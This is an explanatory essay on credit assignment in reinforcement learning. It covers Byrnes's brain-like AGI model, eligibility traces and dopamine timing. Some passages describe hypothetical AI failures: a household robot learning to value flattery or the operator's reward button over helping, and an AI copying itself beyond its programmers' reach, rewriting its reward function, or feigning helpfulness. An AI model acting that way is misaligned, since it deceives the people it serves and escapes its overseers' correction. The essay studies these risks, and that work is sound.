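# Reward timing and which thoughts gain value

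## How a reward changes what a learner values

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a reward, a signal of how well things are going at the moment. The term comes from psychology, where it covers cases such as a child learning not to touch a hot stove after touching it once. Computer scientists now use it for programs that teach themselves chess or Go. The reward is just a number, and it doesn't identify which of the things the learner has just done, seen or thought about made things go well. The learner therefore needs a way to divide the credit among them. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

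Textbooks usually describe credit for a reward as divided among situations and actions. A learner that plans ahead also has ideas, and a reward can make some of them attractive. This matters because the learner will later make plans to bring about the ideas it finds attractive. Which ideas become attractive depends partly on timing, because ideas come and go within seconds and the reward arrives at one particular moment.

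Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, studies this problem in brain-like AGI, starting from the human brain. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that could invent technologies and carry out complex projects, and that would learn by algorithms similar to those the human brain uses within a lifetime.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

In *Two subsystems*, a post from his introductory series that he last revised in January 2026, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. His only criterion is whether a region starts out empty and learns its contents within a lifetime, as the learning part does. The learning part makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and its output is more or less random early in life. The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus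 and brainstem, and the genome fixes most of its circuits in advance. It runs reflexes such as goosebumps in the cold and sends the learning part the signals that train it, including reward.

Byrnes compares this to game-playing programs, where one and the same algorithm becomes good at chess under one reward and at Go under another. A squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex may run broadly similar algorithms too. The squirrel's brainstem issues reward for burying nuts, the person's for gaining status, and the two animals end up with very different skills. (Byrnes admits that this is oversimplified.)

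The learning part builds a world-model, a huge web of learned units that predicts upcoming sensory input. Each unit is called a concept, and might stand for grass, standing up or being in debt. A thought is the set of concepts active together at one moment. Thoughts in this sense include perceptions, memories and plans, so "I'm going out for milk" and the sight of a dog in the road are both thoughts.

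The steering part has no direct access to any of these concepts. Evolution could not have wired a reward to the concept of debt, because the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons in a particular cortex will store it. Byrnes thinks this explains why brains process the senses twice. In mice, a fixed brainstem circuit detects dark shapes expanding overhead, which are often birds, and makes the mouse flee without involving the visual cortex. Taste signals likewise go both to the cortex and to the medulla, in the brainstem.

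The circuits that issue reward can respond to sugar on the tongue, but they cannot attach the reward to "cake" rather than "birthday" or "Tuesday". They set only the reward's size and timing. Which thoughts get credit for the reward depends on what the learning part is doing around the time it arrives.

A reward need not coincide with any outside event. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes a person who hears a confusing remark from someone important and realises an hour later that it was a compliment, which is when the reward comes.

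### How a concept acquires value

Value, which Byrnes calls valence, is the learned estimate of how good a thought or concept is. The learning part estimates it from past rewards, and it is available before anything good or bad has happened. Reward, by contrast, comes from the steering part and reflects how things are going now.

Byrnes proposes that the brain makes such estimates with circuits he calls thought assessors, located mainly in the striatum and neighbouring regions. Each one takes in the active concepts and learns to predict one of the steering part's signals. One might predict tears and another salivation, while a third predicts how good the thought is overall. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, an assessor starts with connections from many neurons, keeps those that help it predict its signal, and weakens the others.

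His own half-joking example is a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake. Before his first bite, he would have said it was going to taste very good, but his thought assessors predicted only a mild reaction. When the taste reached the fixed circuits in his brainstem, they reacted intensely, and the mismatch sent a correction back to the assessors. The concept "myself eating prinsesstårta" was active when the correction arrived, so it gained value. Ever since, even idle thoughts that contain this concept have had some appeal. Two years later, he was planning to get another slice, partly by dropping hints to his family in blog posts before his birthday.

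Byrnes tells this story in words. The simplest equation that fits it is one that machine learning has used for decades:

change in a concept's value = learning rate × prediction error × the concept's activity

or, in symbols, Δvᵢ = α · δ · xᵢ. The activity xᵢ is how strongly concept i figures in the thought, say from 0 to 1. The learning rate α is a small number that sets how far one experience can move an estimate. In this simplest version the value V of a whole thought is the sum, over all its concepts, of each concept's value times its activity. The prediction error δ is what the learner received plus what it now expects, minus what it expected a moment before:

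δ = r + V(now) − V(a moment before)

where r is the reward. Most versions also multiply V(now) by a discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that makes distant reward count for less. Because V(now) appears in the formula, a promising new thought can produce a positive error before any reward has come, a process known as bootstrapping.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that just before the bite a thought contains "eating this cake" at an activity of 1 and "sitting in my aunt's kitchen" at 0.5, and that the thought has a total value of 2. The bite brings a reward of 10, and no further reward is expected, so the prediction error is 10 + 0 − 2 = 8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the cake concept gains 0.8 and the kitchen concept gains 0.4. An inactive concept, such as "filing a tax return", gains nothing. The next time the thought occurs, its value is 3, so the same reward produces an error of 7. With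 repetition, the error shrinks towards zero and learning stops.

The kitchen gained value even though it did nothing to make the cake taste good, because the rule credits whichever concepts were active, whether or not they caused the reward. Later experience can partly correct this. If the learner visits the kitchen and finds no cake, the reward is smaller than expected, the error is negative, and the kitchen loses value. But this correction comes only after the kitchen has gained value, and it requires occasions when one concept is active without the other.

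### Why a planner acts on value

A learner deciding whether to carry out a plan has not yet received the reward for it. In Byrnes's account of decision-making, the brain relies instead on an estimate of the plan's value. A thought with positive value persists, calls up further thoughts and can go on to control the muscles, while a thought with negative value is replaced by another. The estimate stands unless the steering part of the brain overrules it, which it can do when it has evidence of its own, such as pain or the taste of food.

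This means that a learner can turn down a plan that would bring it a large reward. Byrnes gives the example of a highly addictive drug in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), his reply to a book chapter by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. Taking the drug would produce a high reward, but many people refuse to try it because they do not want to become addicts. The thought of taking it has a low value for them, so they don't take it and never receive the reward that might have changed that value. Some people even change what their brains will find rewarding, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram or an opioid addict takes naltrexone.

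This example is somewhat weak evidence that value and expected reward are separate quantities, because these people may simply be far-sighted. Addiction brings plenty of misery later, so they may be maximising reward over a whole life. Byrnes gives a stronger example. He has never taken cocaine and is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, yet the thought of taking it is close to neutral for him. Reading about the drug has changed his world-model but left the value of the thought roughly where it was. A first dose would change that value quickly.

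This is good for the person who refuses the drug, but it can be a problem for a programmer who has written a reward function, the code that computes the reward, and hopes that a machine will come to care about the right thing. Training pulls value towards reward in situations the learner has been through, but value and reward can differ in new situations, which an inventive planner seeks out. After the machine has carried out a plan, the reward will correct the estimate for next time. Byrnes points out that this correction comes too late for some plans, such as a plan by the machine to copy itself out of the programmers' reach or to rewrite its own reward function. What the machine does in such cases depends on which concepts had already gained value.

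### How much of this is conjecture

No brain-like AGI exists yet, as Byrnes says in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, his January 2026 announcement of the revised series. He guesses that a superintelligent one is between 5 and 25 years away, though it might be more or less. He describes its algorithm as a yet-to-be-invented variation on actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. A model-based system plans with a world-model. In an actor-critic system, one component proposes what to do and another, the critic, estimates how good the proposals are. Programs of this general type already exist, but we can only guess whether a future general intelligence will update the value of its concepts by anything like the rule above.

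The neuroscience is also unsettled. The *Asterisk* essay, though sympathetic to Byrnes, describes his theory as "far from validated in its details" and the thought assessors as a hypothesis that nobody has fully worked out, either biologically or as an algorithm. As evidence for the theory, the essay cites dopamine neurons whose responses closely parallel prediction errors, and the fruit fly, which has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron serving different compartments of its main centre for associative learning. That arrangement would suit a brain with many separate assessors, but it doesn't prove that people have them. Byrnes himself lists a tradition that would probably reject his starting point, including the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution built a good deal of specific content into the cortex.

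General intelligence might instead come from large language models. The *Asterisk* essay concedes that Byrnes's model of the brain would then have little relevance to AI safety. Claims about the learning rule are more secure than the forecast, because the rule's consequences follow from arithmetic and hold for any learner that uses it.

### A household robot

Byrnes expects the source code of a brain-like AGI would have a slot where programmers could put any reward function they liked. Suppose someone installs such a system in a household robot and uses about the simplest reward function possible. An operator watches the robot work and presses a button to deliver a reward when it has done something good.

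The robot steadies an old man as he gets up from his chair. Three thoughts occur in sequence in its world-model, each lasting one second: H, "the person is being helped"; S, "the person smiles"; and B, "the operator reaches for the button". The reward comes as B ends. Real thoughts would overlap and each would contain many more concepts, but this simplified version is enough to pose the problem.

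The designer wants H to gain the value, so H is the intended concept. S and B are adjacent concepts because they are active close enough to the same moment that they can gain the value. Nobody has made a mistake, since the robot did help and the operator was right to press the button.

If the value goes to S, the robot will favour plans that lead to smiles, and flattering people may work as well as helping them. If it goes to B, the robot will favour plans that bring the operator's hand to the button, including plans in which nobody gets any help. As long as help, smile and button always come together, the operator may see no difference between these robots and the intended one. Their behaviour will differ when the robot thinks of a way to get one without the others.

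H ends two seconds before the reward arrives. Whether it gains any value depends on how much of it is still active, whether its earlier activity left an eligibility trace (a temporary mark that lets a later prediction error change its value), and whether B and S, after gaining value themselves, pass some back to H through bootstrapping.

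## What it means for a thought to be active when reward arrives

Byrnes answers the question of what the household robot will come to value with a first approximation: "Whatever thought is active right now gets the credit." He calls this the obvious rule because it is what supervised learning does by default, and he thinks the thought assessors learn that way. In supervised learning, a program makes a prediction, compares it with the right answer and adjusts itself to reduce the error.

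Calculus shows why an inactive concept's value doesn't change. Suppose an assessor predicts V, again the sum of vᵢ·xᵢ over all the concepts, and the right answer is T. A common measure of the error is ½(T − V)². Its slope with respect to vᵢ is −(T − V)·xᵢ, so the error falls fastest when each vᵢ changes in proportion to (T − V)·xᵢ. With T − V as the prediction error δ, this gives the same rule as before, Δvᵢ = α·δ·xᵢ. If xᵢ is zero, no change to vᵢ could have improved the prediction, and the rule keeps vᵢ the same.

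A designer can argue that the intended concept gains value because it is active when a positive error arrives, and the learner corrects each error by changing the values of the inputs active at that moment.

The argument is valid as long as the concept is among the assessor's inputs and the learning rate isn't zero at that moment. But it doesn't imply that only the intended concept gains value.

### Three concepts and one reward

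Suppose the reward arrives while the robot is steadying the old man. The prediction error is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The concept "the person is being helped" is fully active. The operator happens to be saying "well done", and the robot is dimly aware of being in the kitchen.

| Concept | Activity | Gain from one reward | Value after many rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is being helped | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
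| A voice says "well done" | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| The kitchen | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

The last column assumes that all three values start at zero, the reward is always 1, and the three concepts always appear together at these strengths. Once the values reach those in the column, the robot predicts the reward perfectly, so a concept that joined the thought only then would gain almost nothing. The robot ends up valuing praise four-fifths as much as helping.

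Later rewards of the same kind won't correct this mistake, because many sets of values predict the reward equally well. For example, helping could have a value of 1, or the voice a value of 1.25, with zero for the rest. The rule arrives at the mixture in the table only because every value started at zero and rose in proportion to how active its thought was.

Reward timing can separate two concepts only if, at some moment, one is more active relative to the other than usual. If their activities keep the same proportions throughout, moving the reward a second earlier or later won't separate them.

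Varying the circumstances can sometimes shift value away from thoughts that merely happened to be active when reward arrived. Suppose the operator starts giving half the rewards in silence. On a silent occasion, helping and the kitchen together predict only 0.66, so the error is positive and both gain value. The next time the voice is present, the three together predict more than 1, so the error is negative and all three lose a little. Helping and the kitchen recover on the silent occasions, but the voice doesn't, so its value gradually disappears. The kitchen keeps a share until the robot earns rewards in other rooms.

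Some thoughts that accompany reward are much harder to separate from it. The operator rewards only the help he notices, so "the operator thinks I helped" is true at every reward, whether he speaks or not. If the robot has that concept and it is active each time, keeping the operator silent or changing the room won't separate it from reward.

The concept of getting reward is a similar case. If the world-model contains it, it is likely to be active around the time of every reward. Byrnes thinks this timing, together with limits on what each assessor can learn about, might keep the concept's value small. He presumes that removing the desire for reward altogether would take special techniques. A designer could keep the reward signal out of the world-model's inputs, but a learner that found a way to inspect its own program might form the concept anyway.

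### When is "right now"?

Byrnes gives the example of walking down the street, thinking about a television show he watched the night before, when somebody punches him in the back. If his brain assigned credit instantly, the thought of the show would get it, and he would feel a visceral anticipation of back pain whenever he thought about the show. The credit here is negative, but the same rule applies. To avoid this false association, his attention has to turn to the blow before his assessors update, so that "something hit me" has replaced the show as the active thought. He believes attention usually shifts in time, though perhaps a slight false association remains.

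In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes a way for the brain to enforce the order. Suppose someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider comes into view. A fixed circuit in the brainstem detects the spider and triggers a reflex that turns the eyes and head. He suggests that the same reflex forces the cortex to attend to what the eyes are seeing. During a daydream, the visual areas of the cortex can run more or less detached from the eyes, which is why people can picture a dress while looking at a swamp. Once the cortex attends to input from the eyes, the thought has to be consistent with that input. The spider therefore replaces the daydream before the assessor learns.

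Byrnes adds a second mechanism, a variable learning rate. An assessor that learns reactions to sights might update only while the person is attending to what is in front of them. During a daydream, the brain would keep using the assessor's predictions but set the learning rate, α, to zero. A concept could then be vividly active without gaining value. He presents this as a toy example and doesn't know how the brain would implement it. It might block the error signal, or send a separate signal for the learning rate, perhaps using acetylcholine. Or cortical activity might be weaker when further removed from the senses.

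A critic objected that this rule isn't selective enough, in an exchange that Byrnes later copied into the comments on *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. When a spider appears in a dark corner, the cortex is also representing the corner, the friend standing nearby and the fabric of one's clothes, so all of these should become frightening under the rule. Byrnes replied that fewer things are active together than the critic supposed, because attention shifts about ten times a second. The critic then imagined the spider on an old exercise bike in a basement, where anyone looking at the spider would also be looking at the bike, and doubted that this would make anybody afraid of exercise bikes.

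Byrnes more or less accepted the consequence. He thinks the bike, the basement and the lighting each become weak evidence of danger, perhaps too weak to notice when he sees a different bike somewhere else. The evidence would add up in the same basement with the same bike and lighting. If spiders jumped out of five exercise bikes in five different places over a few months, the bike would be the common element and the fear of bikes would become obvious. Encountering several bikes without spiders would presumably eliminate the fear, which psychologists call extinction.

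His reply rests on everyday experience, not an experiment, but it agrees with the arithmetic in the kitchen example. It is less reassuring for a robot than for a person. People see exercise bikes in many places, mostly without spiders, but a robot that trains for months in one house under one operator has few chances to learn which features of its situation were irrelevant to the reward.

It would also be hard to find out which thoughts were active by asking the learner. Byrnes warns that people are bad at noticing split-second gaps in their attention, and mentions change blindness, in which people miss large changes to a scene they believe they are watching. He also says that the cortex can call up its own activity from about half a second earlier, so introspection is a poor guide to exactly what was active at a given moment. A brain-like AGI's introspection could be unreliable in the same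 way.

### Attention against dopamine

If dopamine carries the correction, there is very little time for attention to shift before the correction begins. According to the abstract of *What Is Reinforced by Phasic Dopamine Signals?*, an unpredicted and noticeable event produces a burst of dopamine activity that begins after 70 to 100 milliseconds and lasts for 100 to 200. The eyes usually take more than 150 milliseconds to start moving towards something unexpected, so the burst begins before the animal has looked at whatever caused it. According to the abstract, the brain therefore triggers the burst through sensory processing that comes before attention. Redgrave and Gurney, in *The short-latency dopamine signal*, describe a dip in dopamine neurons' activity 70 to 100 milliseconds after an expected reward fails to come.

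At face value this is awkward for Byrnes, because the signal would go out while the daydream was still running.

But the early part of the burst may carry little information about value. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz (2016) divides the response into successive components. The first detects any object in the environment before the brain has properly identified it, and a later one identifies the object and values it in fine gradations. In *What does dopamine do?*, Schultz adds that novel stimuli and punishers can also set off the first component, and that the whole prediction-error response lasts less than a second. If most of the learning depends on the later component, attention may have time to shift to the event first. Even by the abstract's figures, a burst ends between 170 and 300 milliseconds after the event, around the time the eyes begin to move or a little later.

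None of these measurements settles the order. Eye movements are a rough guide to attention, which can shift without them; a person can notice a punch in the back without looking round. The recordings show when dopamine neurons fire, which may not be when the connections that store value change. Byrnes is also unsure what route the correction takes to the assessors he proposes. His ordering seems plausible, but the evidence seems to leave room for timing errors of about a tenth of a second.

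These delays matter most when the reward comes as a surprise from outside. When someone realises that a puzzling remark was a compliment, the realisation triggers the reward, so the right thought is already active.

A programmer could avoid the race by making the world-model always take in the latest event before any value changes. That would make the order reliable, but it might make the household robot worse. Turning attention to the latest event keeps Byrnes from blaming a television show because the spider that seizes his attention also set off the alarm. In the robot's case, the most recent and noticeable event is the operator reaching for the button. The same reflex would bring the button into the robot's thought and push the old man out, so the credit would go to the button.

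### Two ways of thinking about the same event

Attention also decides how a thought divides into parts. Byrnes describes a simple model of this in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023). He asks the reader to imagine that the person they most admire announces a passion for the moon, and that the moon becomes wonderful to them as a result. What happens when they picture a moon poster on a wall? In the model, the value of that thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts, such as "the moon", "poster hanging on the wall" and "white circle on a black background":

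V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃, where the weights add up to 1.

The weights depend on which aspects the person attends to and the categories and analogies they have in mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the moon has a value of 8, a poster on the wall 1 and a white circle 0. Someone who thinks of the poster mainly as a picture of the moon might give these weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the thought has a value of 5.8. Someone choosing decorations might give them weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the thought of the same poster has a value of 2.2.

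When a reward arrives, the error changes the value of each part of a weighted average in proportion to its weight, so the weights play the role that activities played before. If both people get a pleasant surprise while looking at the poster, the first will mostly credit the moon and the second will mostly credit having a poster on the wall.

If the values of a thought's parts are added, any new part with positive value makes the thought more attractive, but if they are averaged, a mediocre part can make it less attractive. Byrnes gives the example of a prize-winner choosing between five lovely plates and the same five plus ten ugly ones, though he doesn't present it as a test of this model. Someone thinking about free plates will take all fifteen, while someone thinking about the quality of the collection may prefer the five. He knows of no experiment with exactly these options.

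The robot's equivalent of the poster is steadying the old man. It can think of this as helping him or as doing what the operator likes to see. Even if its movements and the timing of the reward are the same in both cases, the credit will go to different thoughts. Byrnes raises a version of this problem when he points out that an AGI might act helpfully for nefarious purposes, so its designers couldn't tell from its behaviour alone whether the thought "I am being helpful" was sincere. He concedes a similar ambiguity in finding an AGI's concept of human flourishing by having it watch YouTube, since the neurons that fire might stand for a person saying the words.

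Byrnes calls the model simple and "not-too-unrealistic", and he gives no measurements of the weights. The model also doesn't easily explain thoughts about losing something. The thought "A supervillain is going to blow up the moon" includes the moon, yet someone who loves the moon would hate the idea. Byrnes suggests that the brain handles this in two steps, first with the moon present and then with it absent, and that the drop from one to the other feels bad. This resembles a negative prediction error, but he says he is still unsure of the details.

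### Wiring limits what can get credit

Rats readily learn to fear a sound that is followed by an electric shock, and to avoid a taste that is followed by illness, but they hardly learn the reverse pairings at all. The classic demonstration is *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966). Rats drank sweet water from a spout, and each lick also set off a light and a noise, so the taste and the "bright, noisy" cue occurred together. Some of the rats then got shocks, while others became ill, for instance from X-rays. The experimenters then tested the two cues separately. The shocked rats avoided the bright, noisy water and went on drinking the sweet water. The rats that had been ill did the opposite.

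This result is difficult to explain by activity alone. Both cues had been present, but which one gained more credit depended on the kind of punishment. If the taste had been the stronger cue, it should have received most of the credit in both groups.

Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia (1981) recalls that some reviewers thought it used too many treatments and others too few, and that one complained that nobody knew how X-rays worked as a punishment. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets, using size and taste as the two cues, and got the same pattern. Shock made the rats avoid a size, and illness made them avoid a taste. In *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, the psychologist Michael Domjan says that the original study lacked important controls, which later research, mainly from his own laboratory, addressed. An obvious check in such an experiment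 is whether illness makes rats wary of every taste, including tastes that never came before it.

Byrnes suggests that the explanation may lie in the wiring. The assessor that predicts nausea might receive signals from the part of the cortex that handles taste and none from the parts that handle sight and hearing, with the arrangement reversed for the assessor that predicts shock. An assessor cannot credit a concept it has no connection to. In symbols, the rule for assessor k becomes

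Δvᵢₖ = α · δₖ · xᵢ · mᵢₖ

where mᵢₖ is 1 if concept i reaches that assessor and 0 if it doesn't. A value in between would stand for a weak connection, which may suit the rats better. The behaviour doesn't show which it is, and a lower learning rate for certain pairings would look much the same from outside.

Byrnes gives two reasons why a brain might restrict an assessor's inputs, even though more information should allow better predictions. An assessor with fewer inputs to consider learns faster, and the most accurate assessor isn't necessarily the best one for the animal as a whole.

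Wiring also determines which error signals reach which parts of the brain. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes imagines a man called Ned whose whole brain learns from every bad experience. Ned goes camping, hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. His brain then becomes less likely to repeat any of the steps that led to that moment. Camping becomes less appealing, which is reasonable. But he also becomes less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system becomes less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. Byrnes takes this as a reason not to train perception with the main reward signal. He says songbirds also use different reward signals for different decisions. The part of the brain that controls the notes gets more reward when the song sounds better, while the part that decides whether to practise gets more reward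 for practising when the song sounds worse.

The designers of the household robot could borrow the idea by giving the value assessor no direct input from hearing, so that the sound of "well done" couldn't gain value as a sound. But the robot would still understand the words, and the concept "the operator is pleased" could reach the assessor from a more abstract part of the world-model. Designers have to lay out the connections before the robot has learned anything, when neither "the person is being helped" nor "the operator is pleased" exists yet. Both concepts will probably form in the same general region, so a connection that admits one is likely to admit the other. Taste and sound are easier to keep apart because they enter the brain by separate routes.

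The rats' taste aversion is also an exception to the "right now" part of Byrnes's rule, since it can form when the illness comes hours after the meal.

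## How long a past thought stays open to credit

A rat that falls ill hours after drinking something no longer tastes the drink and presumably no longer thinks about it. If the rat still learns to avoid that taste, its brain must have kept some record of it.

Machine learning programs can track which concepts were recently active with an eligibility trace, a number for each concept that rises when the concept is active and fades afterwards. A prediction error changes the value of every concept whose trace is still above zero.

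### A mark that fades

At each time step t, the program updates the trace e of concept i:

eᵢ(t) = γλ · eᵢ(t−1) + xᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the concept's activity, as before. The program keeps a fraction γλ of the old trace and adds the new activity. The trace decay λ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much survives each step, together with the discount factor γ. When the program changes values, it uses the trace in place of the activity:

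Δvᵢ = α · δ(t) · eᵢ(t)

where δ(t) is the error that arises as the thought at step t ends. If λ is 0, the trace is just the current activity, and only the active thought gets credit, as in Byrnes's first approximation. The discount factor belongs in the formula because a thought that comes well before a reward should have predicted only a discounted part of it, and so needs a smaller correction.

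*Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) follows the idea of eligibility traces back to models of the 1960s and lists Harry Klopf, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto among the early users of the term. Sutton's 1988 paper on temporal-difference learning introduced the version with λ, and his textbook with Barto has a chapter on eligibility traces.

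The formula can be applied to the household robot, whose thoughts were H (help), S (smile) and B (button), in that order. Suppose each thought takes one time step of one second, all values start at zero, the reward is 1, the learning rate is 0.5 and γ is 1. The error is zero until the reward arrives at the end of B, when it is 1. At that point the traces are 1 for B, λ for S and λ² for H.

| λ | B gains | S gains | H gains | H's share of the total | Time constant |
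|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 s |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 14% | 1.4 s |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 30% | 9.5 s |

The time constant in the last column is the time a trace takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its strength. If each step lasts Δt seconds, it is

τ = −Δt / ln(γλ)

A value of λ therefore means little unless the step length is also given. At ten steps a second, a λ of 0.9 gives a time constant of just under one second. Keeping the 9.5 seconds in the table would require a λ of about 0.99.

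Raising λ gives H a larger share of the credit, but never more than B, because H's trace is (γλ)² times B's and (γλ)² cannot exceed 1. If the traces don't fade, each of the three thoughts gets a third of the credit. When each thought occurs once, for the same time and at the same strength, a steadily fading trace never gives an earlier thought more credit than a later one.

The condition about time matters because a thought that lasts longer builds up a larger trace. Suppose the robot spends ten seconds steadying the old man. With λ at 0.9, H's trace builds up to 6.5 and is still 5.3 when the reward arrives, so H gets almost three-quarters of the credit that the three thoughts share. The designer would probably welcome this, but anything else that lasts a long time benefits too. If the robot is dimly aware of the kitchen throughout, at an activity of 0.5, the kitchen's trace reaches 3.6,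 over three times the button's. Some programs prevent this by resetting the trace to 1 whenever a concept is active, instead of adding to it, which puts H back where it was in the table.

The table covers only the first reward. Gerstner and colleagues point out that programs that learn from prediction errors can manage without long traces, because value also moves back from each thought to the one before it as the experience repeats. They call long traces a convenient way to speed this up.

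### How long should a trace last?

Gerstner and colleagues imagine a baby trying to grasp a bottle of milk. Each attempt takes about a second, and the third one succeeds. If the baby's traces last much less than a second, they have gone by the time the milk arrives and the baby learns nothing. If they last much longer, the two failed attempts gain almost as much credit as the successful one. With λ at 0.9 per second, the same arithmetic as for the robot gives the failed attempts 81 and 90 per cent of the successful one's credit.

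Considerations like these led theorists to expect traces for simple actions to last between about 200 milliseconds and 2 seconds. Before 2015, there were hardly any measurements to check this against, apart from one study of locusts.

Fading gives recent events more credit. This suits the baby, whose last attempt is the one that worked, but not the robot's designer, who wants to credit the thought that came first. The review *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* describes favoring recent events as a heuristic, with a rather weak theoretical foundation in some of the brain models that use it.

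In a brain, the trace would sit at the synapse, the connection between two neurons. The usual theory needs three things to happen. The sending neuron must be active, and so must the receiving neuron; together they set a temporary flag at the synapse. The flag doesn't change the strength of the connection by itself. That takes a third factor, such as a burst of dopamine, while the flag is still up. In symbols,

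de/dt = η · f(x) · g(y) − e/τ

dw/dt = e · M

where x is the activity of the sending neuron, y the state of the receiving one, f and g functions of them, η a constant, w the strength of the connection and M the third factor. These are the robot's two equations in continuous time, with one addition, the receiving neuron's state y. If concepts connect to thought assessors in this way, an active concept leaves a trace only on the neurons that were responding at the time.

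The flags would also explain how a signal as crude as dopamine can produce precise learning. A burst of dopamine reaches many synapses at once, but only the flagged ones change.

### Measurements in the striatum

Byrnes places most of his thought assessors in or near the striatum, so traces there matter most for his account. Yagishita, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2014) measured these traces in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity*, using slices of young mice's nucleus accumbens, which is part of the striatum. They watched dendritic spines, tiny bumps on a neuron that each receive a connection and grow when it gets stronger.

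They used a laser to release glutamate, the chemical most neurons use to excite one another, onto a single spine. Ten milliseconds later they made the receiving neuron fire three times. They did this ten times in one second. At some point before, during or after that second, they used blue light to make the nearby dopamine fibres release dopamine for about 0.3 seconds. They ran the whole sequence 15 times, once every ten seconds.

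Yagishita's doctoral thesis, which has the same title as the article, covers seven dopamine timings, from one second before the pairing began to five seconds after it began. The spines grew most when the dopamine began 0.6 seconds after the start. Compared with the same pairing without dopamine, the extra growth was statistically significant only at 0.6 seconds (24 spines, P = 0.0018) and 1 second (48 spines, P = 0.0027). The article's abstract gives a wider window, from 0.3 to 2 seconds. Yagishita also stimulated the incoming fibres electrically and measured the strength of the connection directly. It increased with dopamine at 0.6 seconds but not at 0 or 2 seconds, though there were only five or six cells for each delay.

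These delays are measured from the start of a pairing that lasted one second, so a delay of 0.6 seconds falls during the pairing and a delay of 1 second falls at its end. Gerstner and colleagues measure the delays from the end of the pairing instead and conclude that the trace fades over about a second. If the robot's traces had a time constant of one second, λ would be 0.37 per step. B, S and H would then gain 0.5, 0.18 and 0.07 from the first reward, and H's share would be 9 per cent.

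It isn't obvious how a neuron could detect a window this narrow, because the chemistry that follows a burst of dopamine is slow. A 0.3-second burst can keep an enzyme called PKA active for more than a minute. Yagishita proposes that the timing matters before PKA becomes active. When the receiving neuron fires, it briefly primes another enzyme to make cAMP, the messenger that activates PKA. Dopamine that arrives soon afterwards produces enough cAMP to activate PKA. At other times, the neuron's thin outer branches break the cAMP down too quickly.

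PKA also became active in neighbouring spines, so it can't single out one connection. Another enzyme, CaMKII, became strongly active only in the spine that had received glutamate, and only that spine grew. On this account, the neuron as a whole detects whether dopamine came at the right moment, while each spine separately registers that it was just active.

A laser experiment on a slice of brain is very different from an animal thinking about something. In *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, Bech, Crochet and colleagues (2023) review the wider evidence and think dopamine probably drives important parts of reward learning by strengthening recently active connections in the striatum, though they say many details need more work. The time scale also fits behaviour in living mice. In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, Tang, Paixao and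 colleagues (2023) found that dopamine initially reinforced both the action that triggered it and actions from a few seconds earlier.

### Longer traces in the cortex and hippocampus

Traces elsewhere in the brain can last longer. Gerstner and colleagues review an experiment in which He and others found separate traces for strengthening and weakening a connection in slices of visual and prefrontal cortex. If the sending neuron fired just before the receiving one, noradrenaline could strengthen the connection when it arrived up to 5 seconds later, but not at 10 seconds. If the receiving neuron fired first, serotonin could weaken the connection up to 2.5 seconds later, but not at 5 seconds. Neither chemical had any effect when it arrived just before the two neurons fired.

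This difference could bias a learner. If good surprises worked through the longer trace and disappointments through the shorter one, a thought that came four seconds before the outcome could gain value when things went well but lose none when they went badly. Its value would tend to rise even if it predicted nothing. It is unknown whether any brain has this problem with value, since noradrenaline and serotonin are not the usual candidates for carrying the prediction error. But a programmer who used two settings of λ could easily introduce it by mistake.

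The hippocampus, which is important for memory of places, has traces of very different lengths. In experiments by Brzosko and colleagues, a pairing that would normally weaken a connection strengthened it instead if dopamine arrived within a minute. Dopamine that started ten minutes or more after the pairing came too late. However, the researchers washed dopamine over slices of hippocampus for about ten minutes, unlike the short burst that follows a reward. Gerstner and colleagues suspect that the experiments have more to do with making memories last than with assigning credit.

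Bittner and colleagues found a faster process in the same region. They stimulated incoming fibres for a second and then triggered a strong, prolonged burst in the receiving neuron. Connections grew stronger even if the fibres had been quiet for one or two seconds before the burst, and five repetitions were enough to produce potentiation of around 200 per cent. Connections also grew stronger if the burst started before the stimulation.

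Researchers disagree about what sets this trace. Gerstner and colleagues think both neurons take part, as in the usual theory, with the receiving neuron only partly excited. They predict that a single input too weak to excite it would leave no trace. *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* presents a model in which activity in the sending neuron is enough. The robot's formula is closer to this view, because a concept leaves a trace just by being active.

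| Where | What arrives later | How long the trace lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Striatum, strengthening | Dopamine | About 1 second |
| Cortex, strengthening | Noradrenaline | 5 to 10 seconds |
| Cortex, weakening | Serotonin | About 3 seconds |
| Hippocampus, strengthening | A burst in the receiving neuron | About 2 seconds |
| Hippocampus, weakening turned into strengthening | Dopamine, for about 10 minutes | At least 1 minute |
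| Synapses whose changes are becoming permanent | Dopamine and similar chemicals | About 1 hour |

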